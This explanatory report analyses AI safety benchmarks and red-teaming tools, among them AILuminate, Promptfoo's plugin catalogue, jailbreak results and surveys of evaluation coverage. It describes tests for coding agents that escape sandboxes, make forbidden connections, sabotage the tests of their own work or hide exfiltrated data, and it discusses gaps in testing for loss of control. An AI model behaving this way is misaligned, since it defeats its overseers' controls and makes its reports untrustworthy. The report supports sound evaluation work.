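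Companies that sell AI had a large say in AILuminate. MLCommons has the tax status of an American trade association. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations with people in the MLCommons working group, along with universities, the research institute RAND and the nonprofit SaferAI. The group chose the hazards by consensus. Companies that sponsored the work could also have their own chatbots included in the first published results. MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by citing its open process and the outside firms that wrote the prompts.

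Legal caution was one of several reasons for building the benchmark, which is meant for developers, for the companies that buy or build on their models (deployers), and for the bodies that write standards and policy. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which describes a preliminary version, developers wanted safer models and compliance with legal standards, while deployers wanted to compare models and reduce the risk of breaking laws and regulations.

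### From a prompt to a grade

In a test of AILuminate version 1.0, software sends the chatbot 12,000 prompts, each in a separate conversation, and records the answers (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Several language models then judge together whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written rules. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and these evaluator models secret, because a developer could otherwise train a chatbot on the prompts or use the evaluators to filter its answers. Developers can practise on a second set of 12,000 prompts.

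The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. One asks openly for something hazardous, and the other uses a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. For most grades, MLCommons compares this score with that of a reference system:

relative score = chatbot's percentage of violating answers ÷ reference system's percentage

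The reference system combines the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and takes the worse of their two scores. A system earns "Very Good" for a relative score of 0.5 or less, "Good" for one below 1.5, "Fair" for one below 3, and "Poor" for 3 or more. "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or 12 violating answers in 12,000, which Ghosh and colleagues deliberately set beyond what chatbots achieved at the time.

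AILuminate's developers consider mistakes by the evaluator models the largest source of error. They tuned the evaluators to miss as few hazardous answers as possible, even though this meant flagging many harmless ones. The resulting margin of error can span more than one grade.

### The categories and their prompts

Each of the twelve categories has 1,000 prompts in the official test. A rough sorting by legal exposure and severity looks like this:

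| | Categories | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **High exposure, severe harm likely** | Child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm | 2,000 |
| **High exposure, severe harm unlikely** | Intellectual property; defamation; privacy | 3,000 |
| **Low exposure, severe harm likely** | Indiscriminate weapons; violent crimes; sex-related crimes | 3,000 |
| **Mixed, or low on both** | Nonviolent crimes; hate; sexual content; specialised advice | 4,000 |

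Some of these placements are debatable. Nonviolent crimes range from vandalism to hacking. The privacy category covers information that endangers someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address or bank account number, so it is closer to severe harm than the breaches for which Italy fined OpenAI. The defamation category covers only living people, so it seems to exclude false claims about a company like Wolf River Electric.

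Neither legal liability nor severe harm explains well why each category has a thousand prompts. A group concerned with expected payments would have given copyright far more prompts than defamation, while one concerned with expected damage would have given weapons more than sexual content. The equal split looks more like a committee's way to avoid arguing over which categories should get more prompts.

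The rule for specialised advice seems aimed much more at limiting legal liability. A chatbot may give financial, medical, legal or electoral advice if it adds a disclaimer. MLCommons tells its annotators, whose judgements train the evaluators, to ignore whether the advice is true. An answer that recommends the wrong dose of a drug therefore passes if it includes a disclaimer, and one that recommends the correct dose fails if it doesn't. Disclaimers protect companies, as ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI win the *Walters* case, but they do less for a patient who takes the wrong dose. Cost may also explain the rule, since checking a thousand answers for accuracy would require doctors and lawyers. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark ignores.

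### What a better grade rewards

The overall grade pools all 12,000 answers, so a violation counts the same whether the chatbot defames a politician or helps with a nerve agent. In practice, this favours work on the category with the most failures left to fix. Suppose the reference system gives 300 violating answers and a chatbot gives 160, including 40 on defamation and 5 on weapons. The chatbot needs to get down to 150 for a "Very Good", so fixing all 5 weapons answers would not be enough.

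| Invented example | Defamation violations | Weapons violations | All violations | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 5 | 160 | Good |
| Developer fixes a quarter of the defamation violations | 30 | 5 | 150 | Very Good |
| Developer fixes every weapons violation | 40 | 0 | 155 | Good |
| Developer halves defamation violations, but weapons violations triple | 20 | 15 | 150 | Very Good |

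A difference of ten answers is well within the benchmark's margin of error, so a sensible developer would not plan around these exact numbers. But larger numbers would create an incentive in the same direction.

MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, which can reveal a weakness that the overall grade hides. If the reference system gave 5 violating answers on weapons, the chatbot in the last row would get a "Poor" for weapons beside its "Very Good" overall. A buyer who reads only the overall grade would miss the "Poor". Version 0.5 was stricter and used the worst category grade as the overall grade. Vidgen and colleagues chose that rule to avoid overstating a system's safety, and it would have made this chatbot "Poor" overall. With the pooled grade, progress on defamation can make up for failures on weapons, and vice versa.

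### Physical harms came first

Vidgen and colleagues published version 0.5 in April 2024 with a list of thirteen hazard categories and prompts for only seven of them. The seven were indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, hate, suicide and self-harm, and three broad groups of crimes (violent, nonviolent and sex-related). They put off intellectual property, defamation, privacy, elections, sexual content and specialised advice. (Elections later became part of specialised advice, which left twelve.)

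The working group built the weapons test first and left intellectual property, defamation and privacy for later. One would expect the reverse if fear of lawsuits had set the order. By April 2024 the *New York Times* and the music publishers had sued AI developers over copyright, Mark Walters had sued one over defamation, and the working group included those developers' competitors and customers.

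The order may reflect convenience as much as priorities. Vidgen and colleagues attribute the six omissions to "feasibility constraints". It is easy to write a request for help with a bomb and fairly easy to see whether a chatbot complied, whereas judging an alleged libel means checking facts about a real person. Even the easier judgements produced errors. The team used LlamaGuard, a ready-made safety filter, as its evaluator, and human annotators found that 302 of 660 sampled answers it had flagged were safe.

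The stated criteria for the list also contained little about lawsuits. A category qualified if the harm was internationally recognised as illegal activity, or if it posed a heightened risk to society (such as weapons) or to individuals (such as private information). The definition of nonviolent crimes excluded acts that ordinarily lead only to civil penalties.

When version 1.0 added the legal categories, weapons went from one of seven categories to one of twelve. The amount of weapons testing probably still grew, so the legal categories probably did not crowd it out. Version 0.5 had 2,290 weapons prompts, but they were generated by running 110 sentence fragments through templates. For version 1.0, MLCommons commissioned 2,000 new weapons prompts across the official and practice sets, though some of these are variants of one another.

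### A forbidden answer and a dangerous capability

The weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. A chatbot may describe them, but it violates the rules if it enables, encourages or endorses making them. Ghosh and colleagues generally allow "common knowledge", meaning information too general to act on, unless the user shows malicious intent. They forbid obscure or secret information, and public information that the chatbot has assembled into a plan.

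AILuminate measures whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, not whether it has a dangerous capability. If a user announces a plan to make nerve gas and a small model replies that this is a great idea, the model has broken the rules even if it could not help with the chemistry. A far more capable model might refuse all 1,000 prompts and earn an "Excellent" for weapons, yet still be able to help a trained chemist overcome a real obstacle if someone bypassed its refusals or phrased the request as ordinary research. A model that refuses every prompt, or understands none of them, would also do well, because MLCommons does not grade usefulness.

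The newest version of the rules partly separates the two ideas. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer from 0 to 2 on both "legitimisation" (treating the act as acceptable) and "enablement" (giving information that materially helps). For weapons, a 2 on either scale is a violation. But nobody checks whether the instructions would work, and language models assign the scores, although Microsoft's red team needed human experts to judge answers about weapons. MLCommons brought in Stanford psychiatrists to study answers about suicide that ordinary annotators might misjudge, but the exploratory studies that Ghosh and colleagues describe include nothing similar for weapons.

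The same method suits the legal categories much better. Maple and colleagues point out that in defamation, intellectual property and privacy, the content itself is harmful. A false accusation does most of its harm once it appears on the screen, while someone with a weapons recipe must still complete several difficult steps to carry out an attack. Testing a thousand prompts of each kind is therefore a better way to measure a company's risk of defaming someone than its risk of contributing to a massacre.

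The benchmark also does not cover what an AI agent could do with access to tools, or what a patient expert could extract over a long conversation. *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI* reports that MLCommons did not design it to measure whether models might become deceptive or hard to control, and that its founder, Peter Mattson, sees it as complementing the work of government safety institutes. Vidgen and colleagues mention "rogue AI agents" as an existential threat in their introduction, but none of their thirteen categories covers them. AI developers test for such capabilities separately.

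### Weapons requests under attack

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate with ordinary prompts, but that jailbreaks made every tested model less safe. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues published a fuller test of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 24 prompts in each of eleven categories, first as plain requests and then as jailbreaks. They left out the twelfth category, specialised advice, for the sensible reason that someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

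| Category | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% |

With plain requests, the models failed about a third as often on weapons (7 unsafe answers out of 192) as on defamation (22 out of 192). This does not fit well with the idea that developers put legal risks first when they train models to refuse. But the evidence is thin, because the counts are small and the prompts are not a random sample of either hazard. A request for a weapon is also easier to recognise than a request that leads to a libel, which may be why the models do better on weapons.

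The advantage on weapons almost disappears under jailbreak attacks. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests, but Maple and colleagues cannot tell whether those models resisted the attacks or failed to understand them. The results are also less certain because the evaluator, when compared with human judgements, flagged 37.9% of safe answers as violations and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. The test left out closed models, agents and multi-turn conversations, though MLCommons has a group working on a standard for agents.

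### A label for buyers

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It includes a testing service for developers to use before release and a risk label that summarizes the results for people who buy or oversee AI systems. In the announcement, MLCommons directly addresses "risk and compliance professionals" and suggests that companies use the benchmark when they vet suppliers. Many customers will probably use the program out of legal caution.

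If the label follows the existing rule for official tests, those customers cannot pay for testing in the legal categories alone. MLCommons requires a company to run every prompt in the benchmark because it calibrates the grades to the whole set. A company that wants a good grade to reassure its lawyers about defamation must also test its chatbot on a thousand weapons prompts.

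## Promptfoo and other commercial testing tools

Promptfoo, a popular program for testing AI applications, lets users choose which failures to look for, whereas a company that takes the official AILuminate test has to run all of it. Promptfoo's catalogue is public, so anyone can count the tests it offers for each type of harm.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. The sale had not yet closed, but Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI on its code repository page. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers of AI applications, recommends Promptfoo's open-source software and offers enterprise customers a managed service. OpenAI now supplies its customers with a tool for finding faults in products built on its own models.

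### From plugin to grade

A user first describes the application, including who uses it, what data it can see and what it must refuse to do. The user then picks plugins, each of which writes one type of attack. Optional "strategies" rework the attacks, for instance into jailbreaks. As NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) explains, the software sends each attack to the application, and a language model grades the reply as a pass or a fail.

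One Promptfoo plugin checks whether a chatbot makes unauthorised commitments. In an example from Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, a chatbot passes if it refuses the request and fails if it replies that it has booked a flight to Paris. Users can also give the grader their own instructions, which take priority over the standard ones. A bank might tell it that naming an investment fund is acceptable but recommending one is not.

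Companies can also add their own rules. Promptfoo suggests that these might come from legal, compliance, marketing or brand teams. One of its sample rules forbids a customer support chatbot from mentioning a customer's credit score in a conversation about a credit card.

### A count of 157 plugins

In June 2026 the catalogue listed 157 plugins under six headings.

| Heading | Plugins | Examples |
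|---|---|---|
| Security and Access Control | 58 | Leaked personal data; attacks on databases |
| Compliance and Legal | 42 | Copyright; housing discrimination; chemical and biological weapons |
| Trust and Safety | 30 | Self-harm; hate speech; wrong medical facts |
| Brand | 14 | Praise for competitors; political opinions |
| Dataset | 11 | Published collections of harmful prompts |
| Custom | 2 | The user's own rules and prompts |

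Eleven of the 42 plugins under "Compliance and Legal" name a US statute, such as the Fair Housing Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting. Two more cite the rules of a federal agency, and one cites a Japanese law on financial products. A single plugin under the same heading covers both chemical and biological weapons.

The headings are a poor guide to why anyone would run a test. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* arranges many of the same plugins differently and puts copyright under "Criminal Activity", along with chemical and biological weapons. The main catalogue lists a test for dangerous drug interactions under "Security and Access Control".

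It is more useful to classify the plugins by what would happen if the application failed the test. Here, a plugin counts as a severe-harm test if it mainly concerns killing, serious injury or sexual violence. It counts as a legal test if a failure would mainly cause someone to lose money, privacy or equal treatment, or put the company in breach of a rule or contract. By this standard, 30 of the 42 plugins are legal tests and four are severe-harm tests (chemical and biological weapons, indiscriminate weapons, violent crime and sex crimes).

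The other eight could involve severe or minor harm. They cover cybercrime, nonviolent crime, illegal activities in general, illegal drugs, unsafe practices, specialised advice, drug doses and the rules on prescribing controlled substances. A wrong dose, for example, can kill a patient or do little harm.

| How the "Compliance and Legal" plugins are counted | Legal tests | Severe-harm tests |
|---|---|---|
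| Without the eight ambiguous plugins | 30 | 4 |
| With all eight as severe-harm tests | 30 | 12 |
| With all eight as legal tests | 38 | 4 |
| Without the ambiguous plugins or any made for one industry | 6 | 4 |

Legal tests lead in every row, but the last row changes the comparison considerably. Of the 30 legal tests, 24 belong to plugin sets that Promptfoo sells for particular industries. Seven of these concern discrimination in housing and mortgages and seven concern telephone companies, so a restaurant chain has no use for either group. The six legal tests outside the industry sets cover copyright, other intellectual property, children's privacy, student records, leaked documents and unauthorised contracts.

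Under the strict rule, eight tests in the whole catalogue, or 5%, concern severe harm. The additional four cover homemade bombs, child exploitation, self-harm and sexual or violent roleplay involving minors. Including every plugin that might plausibly concern severe harm, such as those for medical errors, dangerous stunts and malicious code, raises the total to 33, or 21%. The eleven collections of published prompts could raise it further, since several mix many kinds of harm.

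These numbers depend on how Promptfoo divides topics into plugins. It has seven plugins for housing discrimination and one for biological weapons, but it could have written one for the first or seven for the second. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, lists "50+ vulnerability types" for Promptfoo, about a third of Promptfoo's own total.

None of this is evidence that tests for legal liability crowd out tests for severe harm. A software catalogue has no fixed length, so the telecoms plugins that Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list for January 2026 did not need to replace a weapons plugin. They did use engineers' time, which was presumably scarce in a company of 23 people. But it is unclear whether those engineers would otherwise have written more tests for severe harm, since telecoms companies would not have paid for such tests.

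### Sandboxes and sabotaged tests

Fifteen of the security plugins test coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Two of these plugins are bundles of the others. Of the rest, "Sandbox Read Escape" and "Sandbox Write Escape" check whether an agent reads or changes files outside the area it is restricted to. "Network Egress Bypass" checks whether it makes forbidden outbound connections. "Verifier Sabotage" checks whether it weakens the tests of its work instead of fixing the code, and "Steganographic Exfiltration" checks whether it hides sensitive data in its output.

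Businesses want these plugins for ordinary security reasons, such as stopping a coding agent from leaking passwords or shipping broken software. But an AI system that leaves its sandbox and tampers with the checks on its work is also doing, on a small scale, what people who worry about loss of control fear from much more capable systems. The first section's model predicts little testing for loss of control, because a company's legal exposure to it is low. Customers still pay for some of this testing, because early forms of the problem already cause them trouble.

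If these fifteen also count as severe-harm tests, the broad total rises from 33 to 48, or 31% of the catalogue. That count is generous, because some of the plugins test whether an outsider can trick the agent with instructions hidden in a file, which is a different problem from an agent that resists control on its own. An agent may also stay in its sandbox during a short test only because the test gave it no reason to leave.

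Promptfoo has a "Goal Misalignment" plugin, which it lists under "Brand". The plugin tests whether a system recognises that a measurable target, such as the number of support tickets closed, can differ from the real objective. Recognising this is useful in a business adviser, but a system could pass the test and still pursue goals its developers never intended.

### What other tools cover

Promptfoo is unusual in having many legal plugins. The table compares five other tools. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent automates attacks with PyRIT, the framework the company's red team built. NVIDIA's garak is an open-source scanner that, according to NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins*, also runs inside a commercial product. Start-ups offer DeepTeam and Giskard as open-source software. Cisco publishes a leaderboard that compares models under attack. The table's entries for the first four describe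 their documentation in 2025.

| Tool | Legal exposure | Severe harm | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Protected text; leaks of sensitive data | Violence, including weapons; self-harm | Hateful and sexual content; insecure code |
| garak | Passages copied from books and news articles | Malware; some requests for dangerous help | Jailbreaks; hidden instructions; slurs |
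| DeepTeam | Copyright and trademarks; personal data; bias | Weapons; violent crime; child exploitation | Access control; attacks on databases |
| Giskard | Leaked information; discrimination | One broad category for harmful content | False statements; hidden instructions |
| Cisco | Copyrighted and branded content | Biological weapons; bomb threats; child sexual abuse | Bullying; bank fraud; disguised profanity |

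Every tool covers some of both kinds of harm, but none of the others has a set of plugins for individual statutes comparable to Promptfoo's. Microsoft's agent started with the more physical harms. Its first public version, in April 2025, tested only for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm-related content, and tests for protected text came later. The reason may again be partly practical, since Microsoft already had software that graded those four types of content. AILuminate added tests in a similar order.

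Some vendors give legal liability its own category. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security software, has one called "legal_ip_liability", separate from its categories for privacy, bias and self-harm. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* instead organises attacks by type of harmful content and reports which ones got past the model's safeguards.

On weapons, all these tools share AILuminate's limitation, because they test for forbidden answers and not for dangerous capabilities.

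### Lawyers as the red team

The law firm DLA Piper sells a service that comes much closer to testing purely for legal liability than anything in the software catalogues. In "legal red teaming", which it introduced in June 2024, lawyers converse with a client's AI system and try to make it say something unlawful. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) explains that the lawyers judge the system's answers against the law. A technical red team looks for ways to break into a system or get round its restrictions. The lawyers also check what the system says to an ordinary customer, because an application can work as its engineers intended and still violate a consumer protection rule they did not know about.

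The firm's clients include Fortune 100 and Fortune 500 companies whose products were expected to reach millions of people. It has tested a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and for physicians, and one organisation's internal assistant. Its lawyers look for breaches of various rules, including those on consumer protection, children's privacy, intellectual property and the unlicensed practice of medicine. They also try to provoke political or brand-related remarks that would embarrass the client.

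Testing for legal liability can still prevent serious injuries. DLA Piper mentions chatbots that recommend the wrong medicine for a particular user or give unsafe do-it-yourself instructions. A lawyer who tests a chatbot for patients is looking for behavior that could lead to negligence or product liability claims, and avoiding those claims means keeping the chatbot from hurting patients. Liability gives a client little reason to test its shopping assistant for help with biological weapons, because the client is unlikely to face a claim over them.

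Some laws reward companies for red teaming. DLA Piper points to Colorado's AI Act, which as it stood in 2025 gave companies a defence if they found a violation through red teaming and then fixed it. That defence encourages companies to test and keep records, whereas the *New York Times* litigation gives developers a reason to avoid creating evidence.

DLA Piper's account also describes conditions in which legal tests could displace others. Clients often leave testing until just before launch, when there is little time to run the tests or act on the results. Executives ask for "safe" or "responsible" AI without funding it, and the firm cites an IBM forecast that such work would make up only 5.4% of spending on AI in 2025. Some companies fund development from the budgets of profitable divisions but charge safety work to departments such as legal and compliance. A legal department that pays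 for the tests will presumably want the legal ones first.

DLA Piper sells testing, so it has an interest in saying that companies do too little of it. It gives no example of a client that dropped a severe-harm test to pay for a legal one. It calls technical testing a foundational step and has an alliance with the AI company Scale AI to offer legal and technical testing together. Hiring lawyers may therefore lead at least some clients to do more technical testing as well.

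### The customers are deployers

Promptfoo's catalogue has a legal slant mainly because of who pays for it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the company's customers as large businesses. Promptfoo markets its software separately to financial firms, insurers, telecoms companies and estate agents. It tells insurers that its tests can find bias before a regulator acts on it.

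These businesses are responsible for their own products. If a mortgage lender's chatbot treats applicants differently because of their race, the lender faces the complaint. OpenAI or Anthropic would have struggled to find the fault in advance, because it may depend on the lender's customer data, its instructions to the model and the other software the chatbot can use. The lender is in a much better position to test for it.

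Developers are better placed than deployers to test models for biological weapons risks. A developer can hire virologists and examine the model without its safeguards, and one set of tests can inform every company that builds on the model. It would be wasteful for ten thousand deployers to repeat this work, and most would do it badly. *How Much Does Foundation Model Security Matter?*, by Sauter of Promptfoo, advises companies to consult the developer's model card, a report much like a system card, when they choose a model. It gives the example of the card for Meta's Llama 3.2, which describes tests for weapons, child safety and cyberattacks.

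A deployer that runs a housing test but no weapons test may be making a sensible choice. If its booking chatbot runs on an unmodified commercial model, a would-be terrorist gains nothing by asking the chatbot instead of the original model. The public is little worse off without the weapons test, as long as the model's developer has addressed that risk.

That reasoning does not hold when deployers change the model. DLA Piper found that companies that modify a model tend to keep relying on its original guardrails without checking how the changes affect them. In some cases, users could then get answers that the original model would probably have refused. Technical staff often told the firm that a change had not affected the guardrails, but tests showed that it had. Even replacing a component that only summarised text could weaken the filters.

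In such a case the public is using a different system from the one the developer tested. Anyone deploying a heavily modified model, especially an open-weight one, should check that it still refuses requests for help with weapons. A short test with Promptfoo is enough for this narrow purpose.

### What customers actually run

A plugin in a catalogue costs its users nothing until they run it, and most will never run most of them. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* gives the default settings, which are a better clue to actual testing. Each plugin writes five tests unless the user asks for more. According to a sample configuration from DagsHub, a platform for machine-learning projects, the size of a run is

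number of tests = tests per plugin × number of plugins × (1 + number of strategies).

Promptfoo's setup guide recommends starting with two to five plugins and one jailbreak strategy. With five tests per plugin, a first run would contain 20 to 50 tests and use at most 3% of the catalogue. By comparison, AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each category.

The guide also lists plugins that suit different applications. Most concern a company's own rules, access to other people's records (such as another customer's order history), hidden instructions, misuse of connected software, and privacy. It recommends the industry-specific sets only to companies in those industries. The list includes neither the general weapons plugins nor the copyright ones, so a user who follows it closely will not test for those risks.

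Promptfoo says in *LLM red teaming* that most teams it talks to find it most productive to concentrate on technical security, because the faults of the underlying models are becoming less common and tend to do less damage. It counts harmful content and copyright violations among those faults. If anything displaces weapons tests at a typical deployer, it is therefore more likely to be security testing than copyright testing. Concerns about security and legal liability overlap, though, since a company that leaks its customers' records can expect to be sued.

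Cost is unlikely to stop a deployer from adding a weapons test. Promptfoo estimates that a run costs between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, and one more plugin with one strategy would add about ten tests. Someone also has to read the results and fix the faults, which may take longer than the run itself. Promptfoo also warns that some AI providers, including Anthropic, may disable the accounts of users who generate harmful test cases with their models, which is a practical obstacle unrelated to lawsuits.

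Users who don't choose plugins get a default set. Microsoft's scripting tool GenAIScript also uses Promptfoo's defaults when its user names no plugins. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Foundation Models* describes a separate collection for companies that want to compare models before building anything. Promptfoo considers its security and access tests inapplicable to a bare model, which has no customer database to break into, so more of the run tests what the model says.

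The published figures on use don't distinguish between these cases. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, report that more than 350,000 developers have used the software, 130,000 use it each month and teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies rely on it. Those numbers may include many people who have never run an attack, because Promptfoo also compares prompts and models for quality. By default, Promptfoo's servers generate the attacks for many plugins, including those for weapons and copyright, so the company could probably count how often its customers run each of those plugins. It does not appear to have published such a count.

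## Two surveys of what AI evaluations cover

In 2025 two groups of researchers examined what AI developers test or report in public. One group sorted the questions in six well-known benchmarks by the risks they cover. The other graded developers' reports and outside studies on seven kinds of social impact.

### Exam questions and the EU's list of risks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well popular benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's code of practice, a set of commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The code names four main risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. It also lists 13 capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and nine propensities, such as making up facts, that can contribute to those risks.

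The researchers read what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published about their models and listed 23 benchmarks the companies used. They excluded tests of pure coding or mathematical skill and chose five of the others. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer collection of expert-level questions that the companies' documents did not mention.

| Benchmark | Questions | Subject |
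|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social stereotypes |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday common sense |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | Difficult reasoning tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Expert knowledge and reasoning |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Common misconceptions |

The 194,955 questions were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used an AI model. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched these labels better than two rival models did. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection, often giving one question several labels.

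On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested for hallucination (stating false or unsupported information as fact), 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for bias. The six benchmarks count equally in these averages, although TruthfulQA has 790 questions and MMLU has 115,700. The percentages overlap because a question could have more than one label. Prandi and colleagues describe them as shares of the questions relevant to the code, but they match the paper's tables only as shares of all the questions in each benchmark.

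The researchers also decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the code's four risks, because the code contains no such mapping. The last column below counts only the labels closest to the risk itself.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions closest to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
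| CBRN attacks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 on autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking |

Not one question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

Even the small percentages are probably too high. Most of the loss-of-control questions are labelled "misalignment", but the researchers found that these mainly test knowledge of ethical theories from MMLU's philosophy exams. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and it labelled the same number as tests of hallucination. Without those questions, CBRN coverage falls from 1.7% to about 0.8%. The exam consists largely of hard academic questions in subjects such as mathematics, so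 Gemini seems to have attached the same set of labels to most of them. Only 30 of the 597 questions that the experts checked came from this exam, so such an error would hardly have lowered the overall agreement score.

### What the question counts can support

The main finding holds at any plausible rate of labelling errors. A high score on these six benchmarks gives almost no evidence about whether a model could help with a biological weapon or escape human control. A developer that offered such scores as its evidence of safety would have a very weak case.

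MMLU and BBQ supply 89% of the questions, and their creators built neither to test for catastrophic harm, so it doesn't follow that developers neglect those risks. MMLU is a knowledge exam, and it "tests for hallucination" mostly in the sense that a model can get a factual question wrong. Its share is also inflated, because the figure of 115,700 matches the full public download, which includes about 100,000 practice questions from other datasets. The actual test has about 14,000 questions.

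The sample leaves out the tests most relevant to severe harm. The researchers' list of 23 benchmarks includes one from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the final six do not include it. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but say these are often confidential and are not part of a standard public record. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but it also means that the six benchmarks are a poor guide to what companies test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers' safety policies typically commit them to monitoring two to four of the code's risk areas, and the benchmarks barely cover three of those four.

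The count is also weak evidence that legal worries dominate testing. The code's list has no category for copyright, defamation or privacy, so Gemini could not have found tests for them. Accuracy questions dominate the count. The accusation that ChatGPT invented against the radio host Mark Walters was also a hallucination, but a model's score on geology questions reveals little about whether it will defame someone. Bias carries more legal risk, especially for a lender or landlord, and BBQ supplies 96.4% of the questions on it. But BBQ and every other benchmark in the sample except Humanity's Last Exam appeared before 2023, when Walters and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, so fear of those lawsuits cannot explain why researchers wrote these questions.

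Prandi and colleagues write that the dominance of hallucination, bias and unreliability "crowds out the evaluation of other critical risk factors", but they offer no evidence that testing for the first group reduced testing for the others. Without the bias benchmark BBQ, the collection would have 58,492 fewer questions and still only 17 on CBRN capabilities. The share for loss of control would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, but the number of questions on it would stay the same.

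### Newer benchmarks for the missing risks

Benchmarks for the neglected risks exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) drew 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the code's four risks. They chose the benchmarks for relevance, so their collection cannot show how common such tests are. They also say that coverage remains uneven.

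The companies' results suggest they may do safety work that isn't reflected in the exam count. On a scale where higher is safer, Anthropic's models scored 85.7 for CBRN risks and 59.8 for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's scored 82.4 and 55.4. Both companies did much better on weapons, which the six exams hardly cover, than on manipulation, which supposedly accounts for 88% of the questions. Mistral's models scored only 9.4 on CBRN risks, so a good result isn't automatic, and the two American companies presumably worked to achieve theirs. Weapons requests may also be easier to recognise and refuse than manipulation requests.

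*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 benchmarks for agents and finds that most categories of risk now have at least some coverage. Nine of the 40 mainly concern the safety of several agents working together, whereas Prandi and colleagues had found no questions on collusion or conflict between AI systems. All nine use sandboxes with limited tools, so the tests are still narrow. None of the 40 checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long conversation to save space.

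### How developers report on social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied what developers and outsiders say about their tests. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most by outside researchers. They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports on seven kinds of impact. On each, a report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. The scale for environmental and financial costs was slightly different, because a company can report those without running a benchmark. When two people scored the same item, they gave the same score 85.4% of the time.

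The table covers the 186 release reports. The average scores combine the study's quarterly figures.

| Kind of impact | Reports with no evaluation | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% | 0.91 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 0.54 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 0.66 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65.1% | 0.72 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 0.70 |
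| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% | 0.28 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 91.9% | 0.12 |

Across all the sources, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies by topic, so a study of bias was not scored on topics it ignored. They scored each release report on all seven topics, with a zero for each one it left out. Developers' reports fall short mainly because they usually omit a topic entirely. Among the 61 release reports that cover bias, the average is about 2.1, much closer to the level of outside evaluations.

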